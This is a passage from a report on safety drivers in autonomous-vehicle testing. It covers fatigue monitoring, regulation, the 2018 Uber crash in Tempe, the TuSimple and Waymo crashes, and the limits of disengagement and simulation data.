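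Several raters judge a flagged video independently. They also check videos of drivers whom the camera has not flagged, without knowing which videos were flagged, so the automatic alert doesn't influence them. If one rater sees severe fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor acts at once while others review the rating. The supervisor may suggest a break or, in serious cases, have someone fetch the driver and the car.

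An invented example shows why a company might want human raters. Suppose 100 drivers each work for six hours and are drowsy in one minute out of every 200. Together, they are drowsy for 180 of their 36,000 minutes. A camera that flags 90 percent of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would give 162 correct alerts and about 716 false ones, so fewer than one alert in five would be correct.

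Suppose two raters must then both confirm each alert, and each confirms 90 percent of the correct alerts and 10 percent of the false ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, they confirm 131 correct alerts and seven false ones, but dismiss 31 real cases. The tone in the car should still sound immediately, before they review the alert, because a false tone does little harm. Their confirmation matters more before a decision that affects somebody's job.

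Favaro and colleagues give no figures for how many tired drivers Waymo's system catches or how often it is wrong. They acknowledge that several of the methods need more research, so they recommend using many at once. They also say that much of the evidence comes from tasks other than supervising advanced automation.

A camera that tracks only the driver can't show whether they have looked at the right things. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to solve this by comparing the direction of the driver's head with the positions of vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected. Seven people took turns acting as the safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. At a busy T-junction, the software gave an object full weight if it lay within a 10-degree band in front of the driver's face and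 half weight if it lay just outside.

A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, then labelled 15 of the laps as showing regular attention and ten as showing low attention. This split doesn't show how accurate the labels were, because the algorithm was set to divide the laps into two groups and would have done so even if everyone had been attentive. The researchers also observed that attention fell as people got used to the technology, which fits other research on complacency but doesn't show that any particular lap was labelled correctly.

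The method has a more basic problem with silent failures, because it only checks whether the driver has looked at objects that the car's sensors have detected. If the car misses a pedestrian, the monitor can't check whether the driver looked at them, so it may give a good score to a driver who has missed the same person. The method would be more useful for detecting general inattention than for confirming that the driver has noticed a particular danger. It also doesn't account for drowsiness or track eye movements.

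Some drivers in Volvo's experiments watched an obstacle until they hit it, and even perfect gaze tracking would not have identified them. Waymo's in-car tasks help because they test whether the driver responds. When drivers have had little to do for some time, they may get a question about the current driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Missing one question can lead to another, and missing a second can lead to a call from support staff or a suggested break. Drivers may ignore any question when they need to attend to the road. The questions improve alertness only briefly, so they have to be repeated.

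Another safeguard alerts drivers who might not notice that they have switched off the ADS, for example by tapping the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. The car gives one alert when the ADS switches off and can give a second if the driver does nothing afterwards. It may leave out the second alert in an emergency, when it would only distract the driver.

The consortium recommends real-time warnings about alertness, gaze and hand position, from a monitoring system that the company has already proved elsewhere. A company without such warnings should at least review its recordings periodically. The investigation of Uber's programme later found that footage does little to prevent lapses if supervisors rarely watch it.

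### Recording, privacy and reports from colleagues

These systems mean that safety drivers are watched unusually closely at work. Under Waymo's framework, remote raters watch two streamed views of the driver, and the consortium recommends random drug tests and asks drivers to report medical conditions that might affect their driving. Drowsiness records can also suggest that a driver has a sleep disorder or takes certain medicines. There is a good case for using cameras to protect people outside the car, who have not agreed to take part in the test, but it doesn't extend to using the footage for purposes other than safety. A company should tell drivers who can see the footage, how long it will be kept and when it can lead to discipline.

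In Waymo's framework for managing fatigue, drivers fill in a short survey rating their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on a nine-point scale. A driver who reports level 6, "some signs of sleepiness", should consider a break and then fill in the survey again. Favaro and colleagues say that employers should not use the answers to measure performance, because drivers would then claim to be more alert than they are.

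That promise is hard to make fully credible. Drivers know that the supervisor receives their answers, and that an employer may restrict or suspend the driving of someone whose fatigue persists despite support, since it would be irresponsible to keep sending that person out. Many of Waymo's drivers are employed by a partner company, so Waymo can recommend lenient treatment, but the partner has to provide it.

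In discussions with its drivers, Waymo found several reasons why a co-driver often fails to notice that the driver is tired. The co-driver sits to the side, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy. Drivers took pride in not appearing tired in front of a colleague, and some timed their breaks to suit the other person. They also tended to assume that they were fine until their partner said otherwise, much as participants in Cymek's experiments checked less when somebody else was checking too. Waymo doesn't report how many drivers said these things, but their accounts plausibly explain why two people could both stay silent.

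Reports from colleagues are more likely to work if they lead to help. Under Waymo's framework, an employer can give a tired driver useful work off the road and send someone else out. If that work is paid at the same rate, a co-driver can speak up without costing a friend money. Several reporting channels, including anonymous ones, help people who do not trust their supervisor. Companies could treat deliberate phone use differently from fatigue, just as Helmreich and colleagues supported protection for pilots' errors but not for wilful violations.

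### What is binding in late 2026

Most of this advice is voluntary. In December 2020 SAE International added the consortium's practice to J3018 and made the document a Recommended Practice, a higher status than before but still not law. The document advises companies to pair novice testers with experienced ones. This pairing is for training and doesn't establish a permanent crew of two.

Favaro and colleagues criticise the SAE guidance for suggesting that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. Those drivers have less to do, so fatigue and complacency may be worse. They also complain that J3018 and PAS 1884, a 2021 guide to safety operators from the British Standards Institution, mention fatigue only briefly. The UK government's code of practice for trials is also guidance, and British testers' legal duties come mainly from ordinary road law. The trainer in Oxfordshire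 said his drivers were legally responsible for the bus, much as they would be for any other.

China has national rules specifically for road tests, which three ministries issued in 2021. They require safety drivers to have three years' driving experience, a good record and training from the company, and to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over. They don't require a co-driver.

California also requires a safety driver for its first testing permit. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules that the state adopted in April, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat with the right class of licence. The driver must monitor the surroundings, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. The DMV said the new definition clarifies which tasks it expects of a test driver.

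That definition covers one person, and the advice to train crews in communication comes from the consortium's voluntary practice. A company can therefore meet the state's staffing requirement by sending out a trained driver alone, even in an early prototype for which the consortium recommends two people.

The same draft would require a company to hold a valid permit for testing with a safety driver to keep its permit for driverless testing, even if it has removed the drivers from most of its cars. The company would also need another 25,000 supervised miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, before applying to change the limits of its driverless testing.

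The April rules opened California to heavy autonomous trucks for the first time. The union Teamsters California sued the state over the provisions on driverless trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, according to Popa's August 2026 article, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Both companies must start with a driver in the cab, and the January draft requires at least 100,000 of their 500,000 supervised miles to be in California.

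### The Pony.ai permit

In May 2022, California revoked robotaxi developer Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because of those drivers' driving records. The state requires test drivers to have clean ones and companies to monitor them (Wessling, 2022, *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit*). While reviewing the company's renewal application, officials found "numerous violations" on the records of drivers who were still working (UPI, 2022).

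The permit covered 41 vehicles and 71 safety drivers. Pony.ai said the problem concerned three of the drivers, or about 4 percent (Automotive Fleet). It also said nobody had reported an injury in its 6.8 million miles of testing since 2017 (TechNode, 2022). California had already suspended the company's driverless permit after a crash in Fremont the previous October, so the revocation left Pony.ai unable to test on the state's public roads.

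The state was punishing the company for failing to check its drivers' records, though the penalty may look harsh given that only three drivers were involved. The consortium recommends that employers subscribe, where possible, to a service that reports changes to a driver's record. Such a service could have caught the violations long before the renewal. The case also shows that a rule about records is much easier to enforce than one about attention, because officials could look up the traffic offences of all 71 drivers but could not tell from a clean record whether a driver was watching the road.

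## The 2018 Tempe crash and the removal of the second operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Six months earlier, Uber would have had a second employee sitting beside her. Vasquez had a clean disciplinary record at Uber and had earned a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

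### Two jobs become one

Vasquez joined Uber's self-driving unit in June 2017, when each car carried two operators and the company trained its staff for both seats. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber merged the two jobs that September and October. It had fitted its cars with a dashboard tablet that made labelling events easier, and decided one person could now both label events and supervise the car. The change also let Uber run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training in the second seat, began working alone on 25 October.

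The tablet limited labelling to one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and Uber wanted the operator to press one, if possible, to record whether the situation had been dangerous. Even this light work required the operator to look away from the road.

The NTSB gives two different accounts of the second operator's job. Its final report describes an "event tagger" who used a laptop to follow the car's path and make notes on anything unexpected. Its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which covers how Uber ran its tests, describes a co-pilot who identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate and spoke to base. The tablet could replace most of the tagger's work, but it couldn't call out road signs or identify abnormal driving. If the factual report describes the job correctly, Uber removed a lookout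 as well as a note-taker. Neither document records how often second operators looked up from their laptops.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The table combines the car's data with video from the cabin.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
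| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 m) ahead, and the system classifies her as a vehicle; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The system repeatedly changes its classification, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact, as Herzberg enters the lane to its left |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that she is in the car's path and holds back its brakes for one second |
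| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people and that the company trained them for it. The system gave the operator no sign of the failure until the last fifth of a second before impact.

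Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes of the drive. Her account with a video service had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car reached the public road.

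### How long an attentive driver had

Drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane while following a bend, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her. Once the car reached the straight, she was in the area a driver would normally scan. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. The investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, would have stopped in time. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

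These figures look cautious. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. But the car would have averaged only half its original speed while braking, so it needed about 21 m to stop from 44 mph. It had 74 m available when it left the bend, so it could have travelled another 53 m, for about 2.7 seconds, before braking. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have had about a second to spare.

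Four days after the crash, police re-enacted the scene at the same time of night, with an officer in dark clothing holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the car, could see the first from 637 feet away. But the driver was going 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian, so the test is better evidence that Herzberg was visible than that a driver would have noticed her. She appears in the dashcam recording only about two seconds before the impact, but the recording makes the road look much darker than investigators found it at night.

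### Other safeguards that were missing

Uber's modified Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's software switched both off whenever it was driving the car, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system working. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, the same model of car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

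Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or very abruptly. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert during that second, so the design relied on the operator already paying attention. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

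Supervisors could have discovered the phone use from the cabin cameras, but they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The Tempe site had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's unit caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The person most likely to report an operator for phone use was the colleague in the next seat, so removing that colleague also made a video review less likely.

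Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. After so many uneventful laps, she had good reason to expect another, and complacency develops under such conditions.

### What the NTSB concluded about the second operator

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

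The removal of the second operator is not in that list, but the board criticised it in two of its 19 findings. It accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but concluded that removing the second person "increased the task demands on the sole operator" and took away redundancy that would have minimised the risks of testing. It also concluded that the removal worsened the effects of Uber's poor oversight. The board did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash.

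The extra workload seems to have played little part in the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she last used it about 19 minutes before the impact, when she labelled a disengagement. The loss of redundancy is the stronger part of the board's case. The investigators thought a second operator could have spotted a hazard and acted on it, and would have reminded the person driving of their responsibilities.

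Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a statement attached to the report. He accused Uber's managers of automation complacency for removing the observer when everything was going well. Uber attributed the change to the tablet and to the larger number of cars it could run with one operator in each. Both accounts may be right, since a company is more likely to see the second person as an unnecessary expense when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

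### What a co-driver could have changed

A co-driver might have prevented the crash by discouraging Vasquez from using her phone, or by warning her about Herzberg. The first seems much more likely. Vasquez's phone was in the bottom of the centre console, out of the cabin camera's view but visible to a colleague in the front passenger seat. Uber encouraged operators to report each other and could dismiss them for using a phone at the wheel. A co-driver would also have had more than half an hour to object to the phone, but only a few seconds to warn her about Herzberg.

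Some colleagues would have said nothing, and some might have been using phones themselves. The 18 violations that Uber found don't help to settle this, because they cover months when operators worked in pairs and months when they worked alone, and the published total doesn't separate the two.

To prevent the collision, a co-driver would have had to notice Herzberg almost as soon as the car reached the straight. The callout might have taken 1.2 seconds and Vasquez's reaction another 1.5. If the co-driver had noticed Herzberg just as the car reached the straight, Vasquez would then have started braking 1.2 seconds before the actual time of impact and stopped with less than two metres to spare. If the co-driver had noticed Herzberg half a second later, the car would have hit her at about 25 mph. A full second later, the speed would have been about 36 mph, only slightly below the actual 39. These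 estimates ignore the extra time that a slowing car would have given Herzberg to walk clear. They also use a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is optimistic for a driver looking up from a phone.

The co-driver's laptop could have helped or made things worse. If it displayed the objects the system detected, seeing one switch repeatedly between vehicle and bicycle would have given the co-driver good reason to look up. But a co-driver typing a note about something else would have missed both the changing label and the woman on the road. Vasquez might also have relied on a partner to watch the road, as participants in Cymek's experiments relied on theirs, though she was already watching it very little.

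A co-driver would probably have made this crash less likely, mainly because the operator would have found it harder to stream a television show for 40 minutes beside a colleague who was supposed to report such behavior. A single crash cannot prove this. A better test would compare how often operators looked away or used a phone before and after Uber merged the two jobs. Uber recorded its operators in both periods, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

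### The changes of December 2018

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. The NTSB describes the second person's job as labelling events and redundantly monitoring both the road and the system, but Uber's guide for first responders mentioned only monitoring the system and taking notes.

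The new training lasted at least three weeks and included at least 30 hours of instruction and assessment. It covered communication between the two crew members. Operators who had worked for Uber before the crash had to take at least 30 extra hours on driving skills and communication. This reform most resembled crew resource management, but the published accounts don't describe what the crews learned to say.

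A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who checked the video. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down seven times for at least three seconds each time. If she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, such a system would probably have warned her repeatedly and alerted her supervisor long before her 73rd lap.

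Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Under the old rules, an operator could drive for ten hours in total and for four and a half without a break. The new limit was sensible, but it would not have prevented this crash. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence that she was tired.

Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay, and changed its software to account for people crossing anywhere and to keep a record of where an object had been. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber changed so much at once, and tested so slowly afterwards, its later record can't show how much the second operator added.

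The board concluded that having a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address the oversight deficiencies". It expected the greatest long-term benefit from organisational changes, such as a separate safety department and a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected to finish introducing that system by 2024, but it sold the unit to Aurora before then. At the board's hearing, chairman Robert Sumwalt urged other developers to set up such a system too, telling them, "You do not have to have the crash first" (Transport Topics, *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*).

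A month before testing resumed, Koopman had reviewed Uber's plans on the blog Safe Autonomy. He welcomed the detailed attention to operators' duties and training, but wanted Uber and every other developer to publish how often their operators became distracted. He pointed out that without those figures, the public has to wait for news of a crash to learn whether human supervision works.

The NTSB made six recommendations in letters sent in December 2019. It asked the federal road safety agency to require safety assessments from companies that test on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require an application explaining how a company would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to adopt the same process, and Uber to complete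 its safety management system.

None of the six calls for a second operator. Pennsylvania's guidance did recommend one on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, unless the company gave a lone driver enhanced training. Companies didn't have to follow it, but in late 2019 every developer testing in the state was using two people.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

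Her lawyers disputed the board's account. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that her own phone was in her purse. If the lawyers were right, Uber would be more responsible because work messages had distracted her, but there would still have been nobody watching the road.

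Albert Jaynes Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. He said of the crash, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Before the autumn of 2017, that had been the only job of the operator in the driver's seat. Afterwards, Uber expected that operator to label events as well, although Vasquez was not doing so when the car hit Herzberg.

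According to ABC15's *Backup driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge*, the offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court would reduce to a misdemeanour only if Vasquez completed her probation. By July 2026, three years had passed since her sentencing, but there appears to be no published report on whether the court has reduced the offence.

### Whether the blame fell on the wrong party

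Green finds the NTSB's conclusion astonishing because the board explained at length that people are bad at watching reliable automation, then named the person watching as the probable cause. He suspects that safety agencies tend to apply this label to whoever had the last chance to prevent a crash. He would ask instead who had the most time and knowledge to prevent it. Uber had months to design a safer test and, by his account, took no action when one of its engineers raised concerns a few days before the crash. He also thinks Herzberg had a far better opportunity than Vasquez to prevent it, since she could have waited for the car to pass.

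The board does not assign fault, and its "probable cause" is not a legal verdict. But most people who read that one person caused a death will blame that person, so Green is right that the wording matters.

Green's defence of Vasquez is less convincing. He argues that prosecutors should not have charged her because some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg. Some probably would have, on a dark road with a pedestrian in an unexpected place, but the car's data suggest that most attentive drivers would have had time to brake. Green also says that Vasquez could expect the car to ask for help in good time. But Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and intervene herself.

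Complacency can explain why an operator's attention drifts after 72 quiet laps, but it is a weaker excuse for starting a television show before the car reaches the public road, if that is what Vasquez was watching. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones when it left her alone in the car, and supervisors rarely checked the camera. Vasquez was responsible for looking away, but Uber had far more opportunity to make sure somebody was watching the road.

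## What crashes and disengagement records show about safety drivers

In Tempe, the safety driver looked up too late to prevent the crash. A crew's actions can also help cause a crash. Near Tucson, Arizona, in April 2022, a crew of two tried to engage a truck's ADS when it wasn't working. In Mountain View, California, in October 2018, a Waymo test driver took control of a car and collided with a motorcyclist. Individual crashes can't show how often supervision succeeds. That requires knowing how many failures drivers corrected and over how many miles, and companies publish little about either.

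### A crew of two near Tucson

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck carrying a driver and a test engineer swerved left across a lane of Interstate 10 at 65 mph and struck a concrete barrier. No one was injured. The two had tried to engage the automated driving system (ADS) while it was not functional, according to the company's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. Elkins reported for Investing.com that the driver tried to steer back while the truck followed a computer command that was several minutes old. If the truck was pointing ten degrees off its lane, it would have crossed the width of a lane in about three-quarters of a second, too quickly for the engineer to warn the driver.

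TuSimple called the crash human error, because the crew had not completed all the steps for re-engaging the system. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues* reports that the company then changed the software so that nobody could engage the system unless the computer was fully functional. A former TuSimple engineer considered the change long overdue. Since the software could have blocked the mistake, the crew was only partly to blame. Koopman said the company's disclosures showed that its road testing was "highly unsafe".

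FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, closed its investigation without a penalty. TuSimple (2023) said that NHTSA had not opened an investigation. The lack of a penalty doesn't show that the crew's procedures were adequate.

The crew's best chance to prevent the crash came before they engaged the system, when they were under no time pressure. The engineer could have read out the system's status before the driver engaged it, as pilots check a change of autopilot mode before making it. But a second person adds little protection if both people skip the same step, as happened here. TuSimple's lockout works whether or not the crew follows the procedure.

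### A takeover that ended in a crash

Waymo (2018) described the Mountain View crash in a report to California's DMV. The Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real when a car on its left began moving into its lane to get round a truck. The test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake, and hit the Waymo car's right rear corner. The motorcyclist reported injuries. Waymo did not mention a co-driver in its narrative of the collision.

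Waymo then simulated what the car would have done by itself. John Krafcik, its chief executive at the time, said that the system had been tracking the motorcycle while the driver concentrated on the car to the left. In the simulation, the car slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided a collision, according to Digital Trends. Waymo stood to benefit from this result, but it is plausible because the car had sensors facing in every direction.

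The driver had good reason to take over, but the lane change was dangerous because it required knowing what was behind and to the right. A programme could train drivers to brake within their lane by default and to swerve only if they already know the next lane is clear. A co-driver might have seen the motorcycle on the screen or in a mirror, but would have had very little time to warn the driver.

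Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) calls this crash a "manual collision", and the company marked it as conventional mode on the state's form. A count of only autonomous-mode crashes therefore omits it, although it happened during a test and began with a takeover.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Like Argo AI, Waymo replays takeovers in a simulator as if the driver had left the ADS engaged, a method called counterfactual simulation. The fullest public example is in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020).

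The engineers start with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. They feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software that was in the car, and calculate where the car would have driven over the next few seconds. A newer version would have made the results look too good, because Waymo had used these takeovers to improve it.

The engineers then compare the simulated path with the recorded movements of nearby road users. If the car would have overlapped with one of them, that person might still have avoided a collision by reacting to the car's different behaviour, so the engineers replace the recorded movement with a model of how a person typically brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. If they still collide in the simulation, the engineers estimate how severe the impact would have been.

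Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove under supervision around Phoenix in 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. They also included 65,000 miles without a driver. They counted any contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and driveways | 1 | 14 |
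| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts did happen, but the driver's intervention made them less severe. One of the 18 actual contacts involved a driverless car. The supervised cars therefore had 19 real contacts, or 3.1 per million miles. Waymo estimates that without the drivers they would have had 46, or 7.5 per million miles, so the drivers prevented an estimated 27.

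That figure understates how well the drivers did, because most of the actual contacts were other vehicles hitting the car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Without the rear-end contacts, 31 actual or prevented contacts remain, and the drivers prevented 25 to 27 of them, or more than 80 percent.

This is the best public evidence that safety drivers prevent crashes, but it reveals little about silent failures. Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, such as a lorry driver who failed to stop at a stop sign. In one simulation set at night, a wrong-way driver hit the Waymo at 29 mph after it had stopped. An attentive person would notice these dangers in any car. The car's failure to detect a low object in the lane is much harder to notice, and the study would not have counted such a failure if the driver missed it and no harm followed.

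The simulations can also predict crashes that would not have happened or miss ones that would. Another motorist might have swerved in time, or might have been distracted and hit the car in a case that the model counted as safe. Schwall and colleagues used models that gave only one response to each situation, and suggested using a range of responses in future. Waymo checks some of its assumptions, such as how hard the car brakes, against tests on a closed course. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) write in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that the company would not decide a system was ready from simulation alone.

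Most later work has addressed other questions. For *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its software. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, report that, except when another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind, the software avoided all of the 72 crashes or made them less severe. Waymo's study compares the software with ordinary drivers and doesn't involve safety drivers. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines interventions by safety drivers, but they were overriding a person who drove the car remotely. No company appears to have published a newer count of the contacts its safety drivers prevented.

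### How reliable the driver has to be

Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a test programme must show that the driver and the ADS are safe together. They say it needs evidence that the driver is alert enough to respond in time and will respond correctly, and that the type and rate of the system's failures are ones a person can supervise.

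The risk is again the rate of dangerous failures, f, multiplied by the share that the driver doesn't correct, m. If the programme accepts at most T uncorrected failures per mile, m can be at most T ÷ f. Fortune (2026) attributes to NHTSA an estimate that the average American crashes once every 500,000 miles. The table uses that rate as T and treats every uncorrected failure as a crash. The driver in the third column is invented.

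| One dangerous failure every | Share the driver must correct | Share the invented driver corrects | Miles per uncorrected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 99.98% | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 miles | 99.8% | 98% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 miles | 98% | 70% | 33,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 80% | 40% | 167,000 |
| 1,000,000 miles | 0% | 20% | 1,250,000 |

As failures become rarer, the driver can miss a larger share of them without crashing more often, but the share the driver misses also grows. In this example, testing is most dangerous when the car fails every 10,000 miles, even though it is then 100 times as reliable as the earliest prototype. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision". They think companies should supervise drivers more rigorously as a system moves from immature to moderately mature, which is often when companies remove the co-driver. Their curves are also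 hypothetical, so they show that such a valley is possible, not that any programme has been through one.

The Mountain View crash suggests that the calculation should also include the harm that takeovers cause. Suppose a driver takes over needlessly every 100 miles, and one in 100,000 of those takeovers ends in a crash. That adds only one crash every 10 million miles, a small increase in exchange for catching more real failures. If one in 5,000 ended in a crash, needless takeovers alone would reach the target limit of one crash per 500,000 miles.

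Showing on the road that a driver is reliable enough would take a long time. To be 95 percent confident that a driver corrects at least 98 percent of failures, a company would need to see the driver correct about 150 in a row. At one failure every 10,000 miles, that would take 1.5 million miles. The distance is the same for the other failure rates in the table that require a driver, because the requirement gets stricter as failures become more frequent. Staged faults provide the 150 failures much sooner, but drivers who face that many will be more alert than drivers who have gone months without one.

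### Why disengagement counts mislead

California has long required companies to report disengagements during testing, and journalists have often used the figures to rank developers. The state's DMV counted a disengagement when the system detected a failure, or when safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule does not define "immediate" or "safe operation". According to Waymo's own simulation, the takeover in Mountain View was not necessary for safe operation, so a company could argue that it need not report a similar one.

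Uber's intervention rate depended heavily on which interventions were counted. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports results from a week of testing in Arizona in March 2017. On a loop at Arizona State University, the cars drove an average of 1.3 miles between interventions of any kind, but they had no "critical" interventions in the 449 miles they drove there. Uber defined an intervention as critical if the system handed back control or the driver prevented a likely collision.

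Waymo had reported 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles in California over the previous year, or one every 5,100 miles. That distance is thousands of times Uber's 1.3 miles, but the two figures aren't comparable because Waymo had left out many thousands of disengagements that it considered routine. Uber's week without a critical intervention can't show which company was ahead either, because it covered only 449 miles. At Waymo's reported rate, the chance of a disengagement over that distance would be less than one in ten.

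Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement, whatever the reason, and found that more than 99.9 percent led to no contact in simulation. If the 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1 percent of the total, the drivers must have disengaged at least 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles. According to Chen and Shladover, Song and colleagues concluded that 68 percent of disengagements prevented an imminent collision. The two percentages are so far apart that they almost certainly describe different kinds of event.

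Even a consistent count of disengagements would partly measure how cautious the drivers were. A company can lower its rate by improving its software, choosing easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but only better software makes testing safer. The count also leaves out all the failures drivers missed, which are the ones most needed to judge supervision.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures are a poor basis for comparing companies because regulators collected them to monitor each company individually. The reports also omitted testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California's new rules require companies to report more about safety, so figures from before and after the change won't be directly comparable.

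### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Crashes are easier to define than disengagements. Chen and Shladover compared crash rates on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways, for supervised test cars, driverless cars and Uber's human drivers. Their rate for supervised cars combines data from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox.

| Operation in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
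|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised test cars, December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver, 2022–2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, unpaid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
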